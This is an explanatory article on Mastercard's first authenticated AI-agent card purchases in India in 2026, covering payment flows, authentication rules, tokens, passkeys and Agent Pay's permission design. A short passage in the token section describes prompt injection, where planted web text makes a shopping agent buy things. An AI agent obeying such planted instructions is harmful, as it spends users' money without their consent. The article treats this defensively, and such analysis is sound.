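# Mastercard's first authenticated purchases by AI agents in India

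## How online card payments work in India, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for someone, such as searching a shop's catalogue or placing an order, rather than only replying in text. In agentic commerce, an AI agent searches for products, chooses between them and sometimes pays on the user's behalf. On 17 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the American payments company Mastercard showed AI agents buying from Indian merchants with cards from two Indian banks, Axis Bank and RBL Bank. Mastercard called these India's first authenticated agentic commerce transactions.

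Indian rules require customers to authenticate nearly every digital payment by proving their identity, usually with a code sent to their phone. An AI agent that makes purchases has to work within a payment system designed for a person holding that phone.

### From checkout to settlement

Suppose a customer uses a credit card to buy headphones for 2,000 rupees from an Indian online shop. The customer is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. The bank that gave the customer the card is the issuer, and it approves or declines each payment. Another bank, the acquirer, accepts card payments for the merchant and passes on the money. A card network, such as Mastercard or Visa, carries messages between the two banks and writes the rules they follow.

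Merchants commonly reach the card networks through a payment aggregator, a firm such as Razorpay or Juspay that connects them to cards and other payment methods. India's central bank and payments regulator, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), sets rules for aggregators in its *Master Direction on Regulation of Payment Aggregator (PA)* (2025). Under these rules, an aggregator collects customers' payments and then settles the money to the merchants. A firm that only routes transactions and never handles funds is a payment gateway, which the rules don't cover. An aggregator must check who its merchants are, and it may collect money only for merchants with which it has a contract. A non-bank aggregator must keep that money in a separate escrow account at a bank.

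The purchase of the headphones then runs roughly like this:

1. The customer types in a card number at the checkout, or picks a card saved earlier. The aggregator handles the card details, which must not sit on a server that the merchant can access.
2. The issuer checks that the person paying is the cardholder. Typically it texts a code to the customer's phone, and the customer types the code into a web page.
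3. The payment request goes from the aggregator to the acquirer and through the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks the available funds or credit and sends back an approval or a refusal. If it approves, the shop confirms the order.
4. The network exchanges the transaction details between the two banks and works out what each owes. This is clearing. The issuer has set the 2,000 rupees aside, but no money has moved between the banks.
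5. The issuer pays the acquirer, which is settlement. The money reaches the aggregator's escrow account, and the aggregator pays the merchant on the timetable in their contract.

According to *EU Regulations*, a Mastercard web page on the company's business model, approval takes seconds, clearing usually happens at the end of the day, and settlement can take one to three days. These timings are for a card tapped in a European shop, so they are only a rough guide to an Indian web purchase, but the order of events is the same.

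The merchant receives slightly less than 2,000 rupees. The acquirer deducts a fee, called the merchant discount rate, and shares it with the card network and the issuer, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Discussion Paper on Charges in Payment Systems* (2022). The issuer's share is called the interchange fee. Since 2018, RBI has capped the merchant's fee on online debit card payments to larger merchants at 0.9%, or at most 18 rupees on this purchase. Every company in the chain therefore has a commercial interest in whether an agent pays by card or by a cheaper method.

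### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication and authorisation, two of the steps above, are easy to confuse. Authentication checks that the person or software making a request is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation is the issuer's decision to approve or decline a particular payment.

A payment that passes one check may still fail the other. If a customer enters the right code but has already reached the card's limit, authentication succeeds but the issuer declines the payment. A thief who has copied the number of a card with plenty of available credit doesn't receive the code, because it goes to the real cardholder's phone. Neither check establishes that the customer wanted these headphones rather than another pair, but this hardly matters when the customer has just clicked on them.

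Companies do not always distinguish authentication from authorisation. In describing its processing services, Mastercard includes under authorisation the messages that verify the cardholder's identity, the card's authenticity and the availability of funds. The Reserve Bank of India's (2025) directions are narrower, defining authentication as confirming "the credentials of the customer who is originating the payment instruction". That wording fits a person at a checkout, but it fits less well when software sends the instruction and the credentials belong to someone who may not be present.

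The same directions require at least two distinct factors for a digital payment, with some exemptions. A factor is something the user has (such as a card or phone), knows (a password or PIN) or is (a fingerprint or other biometric). For online payments, the proof of at least one factor must be unique to that transaction, so that a thief cannot record and reuse it.

### Tokens, one-time passwords and passkeys

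A token is a number that replaces the card number and works only in the setting for which the card network or bank issued it. When a customer saves a card in a phone app, for instance, the app's operator requests a token from the card network, which issues it with the consent of the bank that issued the card. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Device based Tokenisation* (2023), a public FAQ, such a token is unique to the combination of card, requesting company and device. The merchant never receives the real card number. The customer must give explicit consent, backed by an additional authentication factor, and can set limits per transaction and per day.

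Tokens for cards saved with online merchants have a similar restriction. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Tokenisation* rules for such cards, the token's issuer must be able to check that each payment request came from the merchant and requesting company to which the token belongs. A criminal who steals a token from one shop therefore cannot simply use it at another. Agent Pay, Mastercard's programme of rules and technology for card payments started by AI agents, builds on this idea by tying each token to one agent.

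A token identifies an account without exposing the card number, but it does not by itself show that the account's owner is present. A one-time password (OTP) is used for that. It is a code, usually sent by text message, that the customer enters to confirm one payment. Whoever enters it could read messages sent to the cardholder's phone number, which is good evidence of the cardholder's involvement only as long as nobody else can read them. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) never made text-message codes compulsory, but the industry mostly settled on them. *RBI issues Directions on Framework on Authentication Mechanisms for Digital Payment Transactions* (2025), the RBI's press release for the new directions, encourages newer methods without calling for an end to the codes.

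Passkeys are one of the newer methods. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on the customer's device and unlocked with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. When the customer sets it up, the device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and gives the service the public key. At payment time, the service sends the device a new challenge, essentially a random number. The customer touches the fingerprint sensor, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. The merchant does not receive the private key, and there is no code for the customer to type or for a fraudster to trick the customer into reading out.

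### UPI and the size of each system

Most digital payments in India do not use a card. The Unified Payments Interface, or UPI, moves money directly between bank accounts, usually through a phone app in which the payer enters a PIN. The transfer and its confirmation are immediate. UPI handles transfers between people and payments to merchants. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a not-for-profit company that banks set up, runs it.

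Gautam Aggarwal, who heads Mastercard's business in India and South Asia, compared the two customer bases in a September 2026 interview, Business Standard's *Credit card growth will come from credible, smaller banks beyond top 5* (2026). He put the number of credit cards in India at 110 million, in the hands of 55 to 60 million people, and the number of UPI users at about 350 million. He assumed that practically all the cardholders use UPI too. The Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Indicators* (2026) show a somewhat higher card count, 122.9 million in July 2026, and allow a comparison of actual use:

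| | Credit cards | UPI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 55–60 million | about 350 million | Business Standard |
| Payments in July 2026 | 605 million | 23.7 billion | Reserve Bank of India |
| Value of those payments | 2.1 trillion rupees | 29.9 trillion rupees | Reserve Bank of India |
| Average payment | about 3,440 rupees | about 1,260 rupees | Calculated from Reserve Bank of India data |

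UPI thus handled about 39 payments for every credit card payment. This ratio overstates UPI's lead in shopping, since the UPI total includes money people send to friends and family. Cards also do relatively better on larger purchases. Slightly over half of the credit card payments that month, 312 million, were made away from shop terminals, in a category that includes e-commerce, the part of the card business that shopping agents would enter first.

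Indians still use UPI far more than credit cards for everyday payments. In the first half of 2026, UPI accounted for 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, because large bank transfers dominate the value figures, according to RBI data in *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Credit card payments grew from 2.2 billion in 2021 to 5.7 billion in 2025, but UPI grew about sixfold over the same period. UPI carried 24.72 billion payments in November 2026 alone, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026).

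NPCI also runs RuPay, an Indian card network whose credit cards customers can use to make UPI payments. Aggarwal told Business Standard that Mastercard would like to take part in a similar way, but said this was largely the Indian government's decision.

### Three degrees of delegation

People use "agentic commerce" for arrangements that hand over very different amounts of control. The purchase of the headphones could go three ways.

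In the mildest case, recommendation, the agent compares models and prices and suggests a pair. The user then goes to the shop and pays as usual. A bad suggestion can waste the user's money, but the agent takes no part in the payment.

In a confirmed purchase, the agent also puts the headphones in the basket, fills in the delivery address and takes the order as far as payment. The user checks the item, merchant and total, then approves that specific payment. The level of protection depends on how carefully the user checks and whether the screen shows the agent's order accurately.

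The user gives up most control in a purchase under a mandate, a recorded permission that lets a payment go ahead later within stated limits. The user might tell the agent to buy a certain model if its price drops below 1,800 rupees before the end of the month. Days later, the agent finds an offer and pays without the user checking the basket, so the mandate's limits have to replace the judgement the user would exercise in a confirmed purchase. A price ceiling alone would not stop the agent from buying the wrong colour or using a shop that never delivers.

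### Why the usual checkout resists agents

Designers build ordinary checkout pages for people, and they often change the forms, menus and pop-up offers. An agent can use these pages by reading the screen and clicking, but it may misread a delivery charge or accept an add-on that a person would have unticked. This is mostly a reliability problem, and better models reduce it.

Suspicion of automated visitors is harder to get around because it is well founded. Fraudsters use automated programs to test stolen card numbers, and resellers use them to buy up scarce goods, so merchants try to detect and block software that behaves like a customer. A legitimate agent can look much the same to merchants. The card's issuer may also be suspicious. The Reserve Bank of India allows issuers to assess a transaction's risk from its location, the user's behaviour, the device and past transactions, and to add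 further checks where the risk seems high. An agent that runs in a distant data centre and finishes an order in seconds could look unusual on several of these measures, even when the cardholder has asked for exactly that order.

The OTP causes the most trouble, and how much depends on how far the user has delegated the purchase. If the agent only recommends a product, the OTP is no obstacle. If the user confirms each purchase, it is a small nuisance, because the user is already there and can type in the code. If the agent buys under a mandate, the code arrives on the phone of a user who is no longer following the purchase, and the payment fails if the user does not respond before the code expires.

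An agent that could read the user's text messages could complete the purchase alone, but it would also see codes for other accounts, and a correct OTP would no longer show that the cardholder was involved in the payment. Subscriptions are a more promising precedent. Under RBI's rules for recurring payments, the customer authenticates the first payment and later ones are exempt from the two-factor requirement. But a subscriber knows from the start which company will charge them and for what, whereas an agent waiting for a price to fall may not yet have found the shop.

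## What Mastercard showed in New Delhi in February 2026

In a newsroom summary dated 17 February 2026, Mastercard announced that it had completed "a fully authenticated agentic commerce transaction on its payment network" at Bharat Mandapam, the New Delhi convention centre that hosted the India AI Impact Summit. Press reports add the names of the companies involved and an outline of what the agent did. Reporters disagree about the number of purchases, and one outlet describes the shopping as simulated.

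### The banks, aggregators and merchants

The cards came from Axis Bank and RBL Bank, according to Biometric Update's *Mastercard brings agentic commerce vision to India*. The payment aggregators were Cashfree Payments, Juspay, PayU and Razorpay, and the merchants included Swiggy, Instamart, Vi and Tira. The same names appear in Hindustan Times' *Mastercard’s Nitendra Rajput*, an interview with the head of AI Garage, Mastercard's AI development group. The two lists match almost word for word, so both outlets probably took them from Mastercard, and neither independently confirms the other.

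Swiggy delivers restaurant meals, and its Instamart service delivers groceries and household goods, usually within minutes. Vi is a mobile operator that sells plans and top-ups, and Tira is the Reliance group's beauty retailer.

An agent would face different tasks at these shops. A phone top-up needs little more than a number and a plan from a fixed price list. A restaurant order involves changing menus, optional extras and delivery charges. Buying lipstick involves choosing a shade, which the customer may want to judge by eye, so an agent that can buy a top-up may still be poor at choosing a lipstick.

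Mastercard already had ties with several of these companies, having brought Juspay, PayU and Razorpay on board in October 2021 to extend its services to merchants. In July 2022 it announced that it had enabled more than 200,000 Indian online merchants to use tokens for saved cards. Agent payments need more than saved-card tokens, but Mastercard did not have to introduce Indian merchants to tokens from scratch.

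### What visitors saw

In the summit's exhibition zone, Mastercard showed an agent that began by asking which language the user wanted to speak. In *Mastercard’s ‘Agentic Commerce’ is ready for Indian requirements, says Nitendra Rajput*, Panda (2026) reports Rajput's description of this step and the claim that the system could handle several Indian languages and accept speech. The choice of language could matter a good deal to people who find an English-language shopping app hard to use, though the payment runs the same way in any language.

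The agent then searched for a product, assessed the website and paid with stored card credentials, according to a Times of India report cited in AI News' *Mastercard’s AI payment demo points to agent-led commerce* (2026). The user neither opened an app nor entered card details. It isn't clear what "assessed" involved; the agent may have checked that the shop was trustworthy, or only read the page to find the price.

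Panda describes agents that find products, negotiate and complete transactions, but the sequence in AI News includes no negotiation. According to The Mainstream's *Mastercard demonstrates agentic commerce transactions at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Mastercard's agents use insights from billions of past transactions to recommend products. The article does not explain how, or whether the agent in New Delhi did this.

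Mastercard's Gautam Aggarwal described the larger aim to the news agency ANI, whose report appears in Lokmat Times as *Mastercard demonstrates readiness for a new era of AI-powered payments* (2026). He said people now open a different app and enter their credentials each time they order food, book a restaurant table or pay a bill, whereas an agent could do all of this in the background from a single conversation. Much of this is still planned. The reports of the demonstration describe a simpler task, in which an agent finds something and buys it.

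"Fully authenticated" referred to both the user and the AI agent. *Mastercard Advances Agentic AI Commerce in India* (Nawrocki, 2026) says the environment was meant to verify both before the payment went for authorisation. Rajput told Panda that Agent Pay includes tokens and passkeys and that users must explicitly allow their use. This describes how the programme works in general, and doesn't establish whether anyone in New Delhi approved a purchase with a fingerprint.

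### One purchase or several

AI News, Nawrocki and Mastercard's newsroom summary refer to a single transaction. The Hindustan Times and The Mainstream use the plural. Biometric Update uses both the singular and the plural within two sentences.

The list of partners suggests that there was more than one purchase. An ordinary purchase involves one card, one aggregator and one merchant, so if each of the four named merchants sold something, the agents made at least four purchases. None of these accounts lists which combinations of the two issuers, four aggregators and four merchants Mastercard tried. The accounts would be consistent if the summary refers to one purchase shown at the summit and the longer list covers others that Mastercard completed beforehand, but this is a guess.

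*India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) wrongly dates the New Delhi transaction to June 2026. The Mastercard press release it links to is from February, as is the newsroom summary.

### Real payments, possibly simulated shops

The most important doubt is whether the agents dealt with real merchants. According to Parameter, a website that covers the stock market, Mastercard ran India's first agent payment in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The cards and transaction systems were real, but Mastercard simulated the dealings with merchants because India did not yet have a complete set of connections between agents and shops.

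The test systems that payment companies offer to software developers usually accept made-up card numbers and never contact a bank, so a real card would be of little use there. The agent probably shopped in a mock-up of a store, and the payment request then went through the ordinary network to the bank. In the headphones example, the issuer would receive a request for 2,000 rupees and approve or decline it as usual, without being able to tell whether any headphones would be shipped.

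If that is what happened, the demonstration tested the payment much more thoroughly than the purchase. Axis Bank and RBL Bank would have shown that they could approve card payments started by an agent. But the agent would not have had to handle the problems of real shops that a mock-up can leave out, such as an item selling out halfway through the order or a pop-up covering the checkout button.

Parameter's article is weak evidence, however. It gives no source for the statement about simulated merchants, although it quotes Aggarwal on other points, and it does not mention the summit or either bank. It also describes Visa trials planned for early 2026 as still to come, so the writer may have used older background material or even been describing an earlier test.

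Other reports are consistent with the sandbox account but don't confirm it. AI News calls the demonstration controlled and "not a public rollout", and Nawrocki refers to a controlled environment. Both descriptions could fit either a mock store or a purchase from the real Swiggy app with Mastercard engineers present. The Mainstream suggests the shops were real when it describes shopping "in real-world scenarios", yet it also writes that Mastercard tested the transactions across apps including Swiggy and Instamart. Real cards and real banks were probably involved, but it is unclear whether the shops were real.

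The public apparently could not use the system afterwards. Mastercard executives told reporters that wider use would depend on regulatory approval and on whether other companies were ready, according to AI News. Panda writes that Mastercard "launched" its agentic commerce framework at the summit, which could suggest that the service was open to customers.

### Gaps in the published accounts

Mastercard's newsroom summary doesn't name the AI model behind the agent, and neither do the reports by Biometric Update, the Hindustan Times, Panda, AI News, Nawrocki and The Mainstream. The Mainstream lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and PayPal as partners in Mastercard's work on standards for agent payments, but doesn't connect any of them with the New Delhi agent. The Hindustan Times reports that users will be able to choose their own agents, so Mastercard may have regarded the model as interchangeable.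 However, a model that often misreads menus would choose purchases poorly even if the payments were secure.

The purchase amounts are also missing. They matter because a large purchase is a warning sign for the issuing bank, which might approve an agent's 200-rupee grocery order but stop one for 50,000 rupees.

The accounts also don't give the number of attempts. Four completed purchases would be mildly encouraging if Mastercard's agents made four attempts, but not if they made forty. None of the accounts mentions a failed or declined payment, but a demonstration at an exhibition normally shows only the attempts that work.

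They also do not state whether anything was delivered. A Vi top-up takes seconds and leaves a record on the customer's account. Groceries and cosmetics need a courier, a correct address and someone to receive them. Without confirmation that an order reached a customer, it is hard to know whether the merchants' systems treated these as genuine sales.

The largest gap is whether the user confirmed the purchase. A person can avoid typing card details and still approve each basket with a fingerprint, so this may have been a confirmed purchase, but it may also have been a purchase under a mandate. The Mainstream suggests a confirmed purchase, describing payments that rely on explicit consent "rather than removing user approval entirely". Aggarwal's description of agents working in the background is closer to a purchase under a mandate, which would have been much more ambitious to demonstrate given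 India's authentication rules.

### In what sense it was the first

Nawrocki reports that Mastercard described the transaction as India's first fully authenticated agentic commerce payment. But the title of the press release Apetrei links to refers to Mastercard's readiness for AI-powered payments in India "with its first authenticated agentic commerce transaction", which could mean only that it was the first for Mastercard.

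The broad version of the claim is doubtful because of earlier agent payments over UPI. According to Parameter, Razorpay had already opened a private beta of agent payments in ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. It used UPI tools that let a user authorise an agent in advance within a spending limit. The beta was open only to selected users, but the public couldn't use Mastercard's system either.

A second UPI project appeared at the summit, where Razorpay announced a pilot with NPCI, the operator of UPI. The pilot let a closed group of users make payments in Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Razorpay described this as the first time that AI in India could complete a purchase as well as help someone choose. Mastercard made much the same claim at the summit, and Razorpay was also one of the four aggregators in Mastercard's demonstration.

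The word "authenticated" does not make the broad claim true, because users of the UPI tools also have to prove who they are and give permission before an agent can spend. The authentication method is just different from that of a card payment.

A narrower claim about cards still holds. These were the first authenticated purchases by AI agents on Mastercard's network in India, and they may have been the first on any card network there. Parameter reports that Visa, Mastercard's main competitor, was running pilots of its own agent payment programme in the Asia-Pacific region, but mentions no completed Visa purchase in India. This gives some support to the wider claim about card networks, but it isn't conclusive, because the article is undated and contains old background material.

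AI agents had already made payments through Mastercard before the New Delhi demonstration. Digital Watch's *AI agents complete first secure transaction with Mastercard and PayOS* credits Mastercard and PayOS, a payments company, with the first live payment to use a Mastercard agentic token. Mastercard's summary describes the Indian transaction as an expansion of what it could already do elsewhere.

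### Mastercard's firsts in other countries

In early 2026, Mastercard announced the first authenticated purchases by AI agents in several markets. It announced Australia's on 28 January and New Zealand's on 17 February, the same day as India's. South Korea's followed on 17 March (Mastercard, 2026) and Hong Kong's on 27 March (Mastercard, 2026). Mastercard also announced others in South-East Asia and Latin America.

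Mastercard's wording changed over time. It called the Australian and Indian transactions "authenticated". It announced the transactions in South Korea and Hong Kong as "live" as well as authenticated, so it evidently did not consider the two words synonyms.

| Place | What the agents bought | Mastercard's term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Purchases with partners including EVT, a cinema and travel group | Authenticated | Mastercard |
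| India | Purchases from merchants including Swiggy, Instamart, Vi and Tira | Authenticated | Mastercard, Biometric Update |
| South Korea | A ride through hoppa, a transport booking company | Live, authenticated | Mastercard |
| Hong Kong | A ride to the airport through hoppa | Live, authenticated | Mastercard |
| Singapore | A ride to Changi Airport through hoppa | Live | Mastercard |
| Malaysia | A ride from Kuala Lumpur International Airport through hoppa | Live | Mastercard |
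| Thailand | A ride from Suvarnabhumi Airport through Elife, another transport company | Live | Mastercard |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Groceries, books and cosmetics | Live | Mastercard |

The missing word modestly supports Parameter's account of a sandbox. When Mastercard announced the Singapore booking as live, it listed India among its earlier authenticated transactions. One of its Australian partners described the purchases there as early, controlled trials. If Mastercard had bought real groceries from a real shop in India, it would have had good reason to say so, as it did in Latin America, where it stressed that the purchases were not a laboratory exercise. But press officers in different countries write these announcements for different audiences, so the missing word does not prove that the Indian shops were simulated.

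The Asian ride bookings also differed in design. They used the same merchant, hoppa, in South Korea, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia, and in at least three of those places the agent came from one company, CardInfoLink. It was mainly the banks that changed between countries. DBS and UOB took part in Singapore, for instance, and CIMB and RHB in Malaysia. This is an efficient way to test whether a new issuer can approve an agent's payment, because the rest of the arrangement has already worked elsewhere.

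Booking an airport ride is a much less demanding test of shopping. A ride has a pick-up point, a destination, a time and a price, and there is little to choose between suitable cars. Payment Expert's *Is Mastercard moving AI payments beyond e-commerce?* (2026) takes the Hong Kong booking as a sign that AI is ready for more everyday transactions, which is a lot to conclude from one taxi booking. The Indian merchants were more varied, offering meals, groceries, phone service and cosmetics, and four aggregators were involved. If the Indian purchases were real, they covered a wider range of shopping than any of the ride bookings, but if the shops were simulated, the ride bookings went further in the way that matters most to a customer, because they involved an actual transport company.

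Mastercard also gave more detail about authentication in these later cases. In Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, the agent used tokenised card credentials that the company authenticated with Payment Passkeys, its passkey service for cardholders. Payment Expert reports the same for Hong Kong.

Some live transactions were tests rather than product launches. Mastercard called the Malaysian booking a pilot and planned to introduce the service commercially in phases. Sinead O'Connor, who runs consumer banking at the Mexican bank Banamex, described its transaction as a test of how such a purchase performs "under real authorization conditions", according to Mastercard. The payment and the bank's authorization were real, but the bank was still learning what controls it would need.

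At least two payments by AI agents have been called Europe's first. Payment Expert describes a March 2026 payment with the Spanish bank Santander as the continent's first live one. Later in the year, PaymentsJournal's *ING Completes Europe’s First Fully Agentic Transaction* made a similar claim for the Dutch bank ING, about a purchase shown with Mastercard and the payment processor Worldline at Money 20/20, an industry conference. An ING cardholder bought from a merchant in the Netherlands, and ING authenticated and authorised the payment with its existing security checks. PaymentsJournal compares this purchase with the one in New Delhi. Both claims may be accurate if "live" and "fully agentic" describe different achievements, but the overlap is a good reason to treat "first" with caution.

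## How a user gives an agent permission to pay

Mastercard launched Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, almost ten months before the New Delhi demonstration. Mastercard (2025) presented the programme as an extension of the token technology behind contactless phone payments, saved cards and subscriptions. The programme added the agentic token, which Mastercard issues for one particular AI agent to use. Mastercard also planned to register agents before they could pay, and promised that users would control what an agent could buy.

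Reusing existing tokens saved a lot of work. An agentic token has the same format as a card number, so a shop can take one through its existing checkout form, and banks already knew how to approve token payments. The older token system had no way to identify the agent and no record of what the user had asked it to buy.

In September 2025, Mastercard aimed to enable agent payments for every US cardholder by the holiday season, starting with Citi and U.S. Bank customers, with other countries to follow (Mastercard, 2025). Some of the most detailed public documentation covers the US service, and Indian banks may handle parts of the process differently.

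Mastercard first registers the agent. The user enrols a card, the issuer approves the enrolment, and Mastercard creates a token for the agent. The user then sets limits on a purchase and confirms it with a passkey.

### Registering the agent

Registration starts with the company that runs the agent. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants' software developers, lists what certification covers. The agent must confirm the user's identity and get explicit permission before buying. It must pay with tokens and never receive the real card number. It must also record the user's request accurately, including quantities and conditions, and follow privacy rules.

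An agent that passes joins a registry of trusted agents. It also creates a pair of cryptographic keys and places the public key in a directory, where shops can use it to check that a request came from that agent. The private key stays with the agent. In practice, it should be kept on the operator's servers and not given to the AI model, since people can sometimes trick a model into repeating what it has read.

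Mastercard calls this approach "Know Your Agent". According to The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks* (2026), an interview with the company, it mirrors how Mastercard certified token requesters in the past. These are companies, such as phone wallet operators, that ask for tokens on a cardholder's behalf.

An agent cannot pay through Agent Pay if it fails certification or its operator never applies, but it can still visit shops. Mastercard advises merchants to treat unregistered agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, like any other online customer and apply the usual card checks. If Mastercard removed a registered agent's public key from the directory, a shop following the guide could not verify the agent's signature and would block its requests.

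Certification covers how an agent generally behaves. It cannot guarantee that the agent will understand a particular request, and an operator may replace the underlying model after the agent is certified.

### Enrolling the card and getting the bank's approval

Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* does not let a shopping agent use a card that the customer has already saved with a merchant, even when the agent has logged in to the customer's account, because the issuer would not be able to tell that an agent was paying. Under this rule, someone with an Axis Bank card saved in the Swiggy app would still have to enrol that card for the agent.

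Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* shows how enrolment can work. Basis Theory stores card data for other businesses, and its guide covers Visa and Mastercard payments in the United States. The company has since replaced the interface it describes with a newer one, but the guide sets out the whole sequence:

1. The user types the card number into a form that Basis Theory controls, so the shopping app never handles the number. The app receives a reference to the stored card.
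2. The app asks to enrol the card for a particular agent and supplies the user's email address. The enrolment is now pending.
3. For a Mastercard, a window opens on a page hosted by Mastercard, where the user proves ownership of the card.
4. Basis Theory's server confirms the result directly with Mastercard, and the enrolment becomes active. The direct check matters because a tampered app could otherwise report a success that never happened.

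The third step requires the issuer's approval. Cardholders must confirm their identity with their bank, using the bank's own method, before they can create a payment passkey for a card (Mastercard, 2024). The bank must also have enabled passkeys for its cards.

In India the bank's own method may well be an OTP. If so, the cardholder enters a code once, at enrolment, instead of at every purchase. This is more convenient, but it makes that one code more valuable to a thief. A thief who tricks a cardholder into revealing it might be able to set up the card on the thief's own device and then approve purchases without further codes.

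Enrolment can also fail halfway, for instance when the network registers the card but fails to create credentials for it. Basis Theory does not retry automatically, so the app has to ask again. Users must be able to remove a card at any time. After they do, earlier spending permissions for that card may still appear as "approved", but any attempt to obtain payment details under them fails. An app that displayed only the stored status would therefore mislead the user.

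### Creating the agentic token

Once the user has enrolled the card, the agent's platform requests a token from the card network. In its Singapore announcement, Mastercard described the agentic token as "uniquely issued to each agent". If a user enrols the same card with two agents, each agent should therefore get its own token, and blocking one token should leave the other agent and the physical card working.

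Mastercard can restrict a token to a single use, one merchant or a set period. The payment also carries a cryptogram, a one-time security code for that transaction. Someone who copied the token from an old order would not have a valid code for a new order.

Mastercard tells merchants that even a compromised agent yields no usable payment data. This is true of the real card number, but a criminal who controls an agent could still make it buy something with a valid token, within its limits. *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, Mastercard's companion guide for shops that let agents connect to their systems directly, mentions one way this can happen, called prompt injection. Someone plants text, perhaps on a web page, that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Tokens limit the damage from such an attack but don't prevent it.

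If the card network suspends a token, spending permissions that depend on it can be cancelled too, according to Basis Theory.

### Setting spending limits

The agent next turns the user's request into a structured record, which Mastercard calls an intent. Mastercard checks and stores the record, gives it an identification number and returns it with the token. The table shows what an intent for the headphones could contain, and how Mastercard tells merchants to respond if the agent's order doesn't match it.

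| Part of the record | Headphones example | If the order doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Total, including delivery and tax | 2,000 rupees | Reject if the order costs more |
| Merchant | One named shop | Reject |
| Expiry | Sunday at midnight | Reject if the time has passed |
| Items and quantity | One black pair | Flag for review |
| Delivery address | The user's home | Flag for review |

Price and merchant are therefore firm limits, while the choice of product is a softer one. This makes some sense, because a shop's computer can easily check that 2,100 is more than 2,000 but may not reliably classify "midnight" as an acceptable shade of black.

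Mastercard requires this comparison only when agents connect directly to a shop's systems. The comparison is optional at an ordinary website, where the agent fills in the same form a person would. The user's limits then depend on restrictions built into the token and on checks by the card network or issuer.

The process also has a weakness at the start, because the agent itself writes the summary of what the user wants. If the user asks for wired headphones and the agent records wireless ones, the basket will match the record and the merchant will have no reason to object. Only the user can catch this mistake, by reading the record or the basket before approving it.

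A failed purchase can also use up part of a spending limit, which users may not expect. In Basis Theory's newer system, a user gives an agent an allowance for one merchant, and the agent uses up part of it as soon as it obtains payment details, even if the purchase then fails. If an agent with a 2,000-rupee allowance obtains payment details for a 1,900-rupee item that turns out to be sold out, it has only 100 rupees left to spend. This protects the user from an agent that keeps requesting payment details, but the user may have to approve a new allowance after a failed checkout.

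A budget that covers several purchases is harder to enforce, because someone has to keep a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with a grocery budget of 300 dollars a month. Its first three orders stay within the budget, but a fourth could exceed it even though the card credential is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, has drafted a shared service through which payment companies could register and look up such instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, also separates a limit on one payment from a total budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* pairs the budget with conditions for reusing the same permission.

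### Confirming with a passkey

The user's last step is to approve the purchase with a Mastercard Payment Passkey, which they create in advance, after the bank checks their identity. For each approval, Mastercard's server sends a new challenge, the user's device signs it with the private key, and Mastercard checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the registered device answered this particular challenge.

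Mastercard then passes on proof of the result. The example record in Mastercard's *Authentication with Passkey* includes the method and time of the check. The merchant learns that the user authenticated the payment but receives no details of the passkey.

An OTP is vulnerable because the customer can read it and be persuaded to give it away. In a phishing attack, a fraudster might send the customer to a copy of the bank's page, wait for them to type in the code, and enter it on the real page seconds later. The bank receives a correct code and can't easily tell who typed it.

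The same trick fails against a passkey because the passkey is tied to a web domain. Corbado's *Passkeys Developer Cheatsheet* explains that the browser compares the page's address with the domain stored in the passkey. A page with a slightly misspelt address may fool the customer, but the browser won't use the passkey there. Taking over the customer's phone number doesn't help a fraudster either, because the private key is on the device.

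An ordinary passkey signature covers the challenge and the web domain, but not the details of the purchase. Mastercard's server therefore has to keep track of which purchase the challenge belonged to, and the user has to trust that the screen showed the right one. In September 2025, Mastercard said it was working with the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, on a credential that would also confirm the amount, merchant and product.

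A passkey check can also happen before the user has approved anything specific. In Click to Pay, Mastercard's online checkout service, a customer who logs in with a passkey and picks a linked card does not need the passkey again to pay, because Mastercard automatically treats the payment as authenticated. This is reasonable when the customer is looking at the basket, but if an agent were doing the shopping, the login would be much weaker evidence that the user had seen what the agent chose.

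If the user fails the check or ignores the request, the agent should get no approval for that purchase. Someone who loses a phone has to create a new passkey on another device and go through the bank's check again. The lost phone remains a risk if another person can unlock it, because a device PIN is enough to use the passkey. A user who gets a replacement card has to link it. Mastercard deletes the profile connecting a user's cards and device after 13 months without use.

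### The 2024 passkey pilot in India

Mastercard chose India for the worldwide launch of its passkey service, which it announced at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai on 28 August 2024. Mastercard (2024) named Axis Bank, the payment aggregators Juspay, Razorpay and PayU, and the online grocer bigbasket as partners in the pilot. The list of companies behind the agent purchases of February 2026 included all of these except bigbasket, as well as RBL Bank and the aggregator Cashfree Payments, which had not been named as partners in 2024.

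The pilot was for people doing their own shopping. A customer chose a Mastercard at the checkout, confirmed with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and paid without a one-time password. Sanjeev Moghe, who ran cards and payments at Axis Bank, described it as an alternative way to authenticate transactions. Juspay's Sheetal Lalwani called it a proof of concept, so it was probably small at first.

Mastercard justified the change by pointing to phishing, message interception and SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets a mobile operator to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. It also cited Reserve Bank of India figures showing that fraud cases had risen by nearly 300% in two years. Those figures cover fraud in general, so they do not show how much of the increase came from stolen OTPs or how much passkeys would have prevented.

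The earlier pilot makes it more plausible that Axis Bank and three of the aggregators could use passkeys in New Delhi. They had at least 17 months to connect their systems and find problems. But customers in the pilot were already at the checkout when the passkey request appeared, whereas an agent's user may first need to be alerted. Basis Theory leaves the alert to the shopping app, which could send a link in a chat or text message.

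### Recording the instruction as a signed mandate

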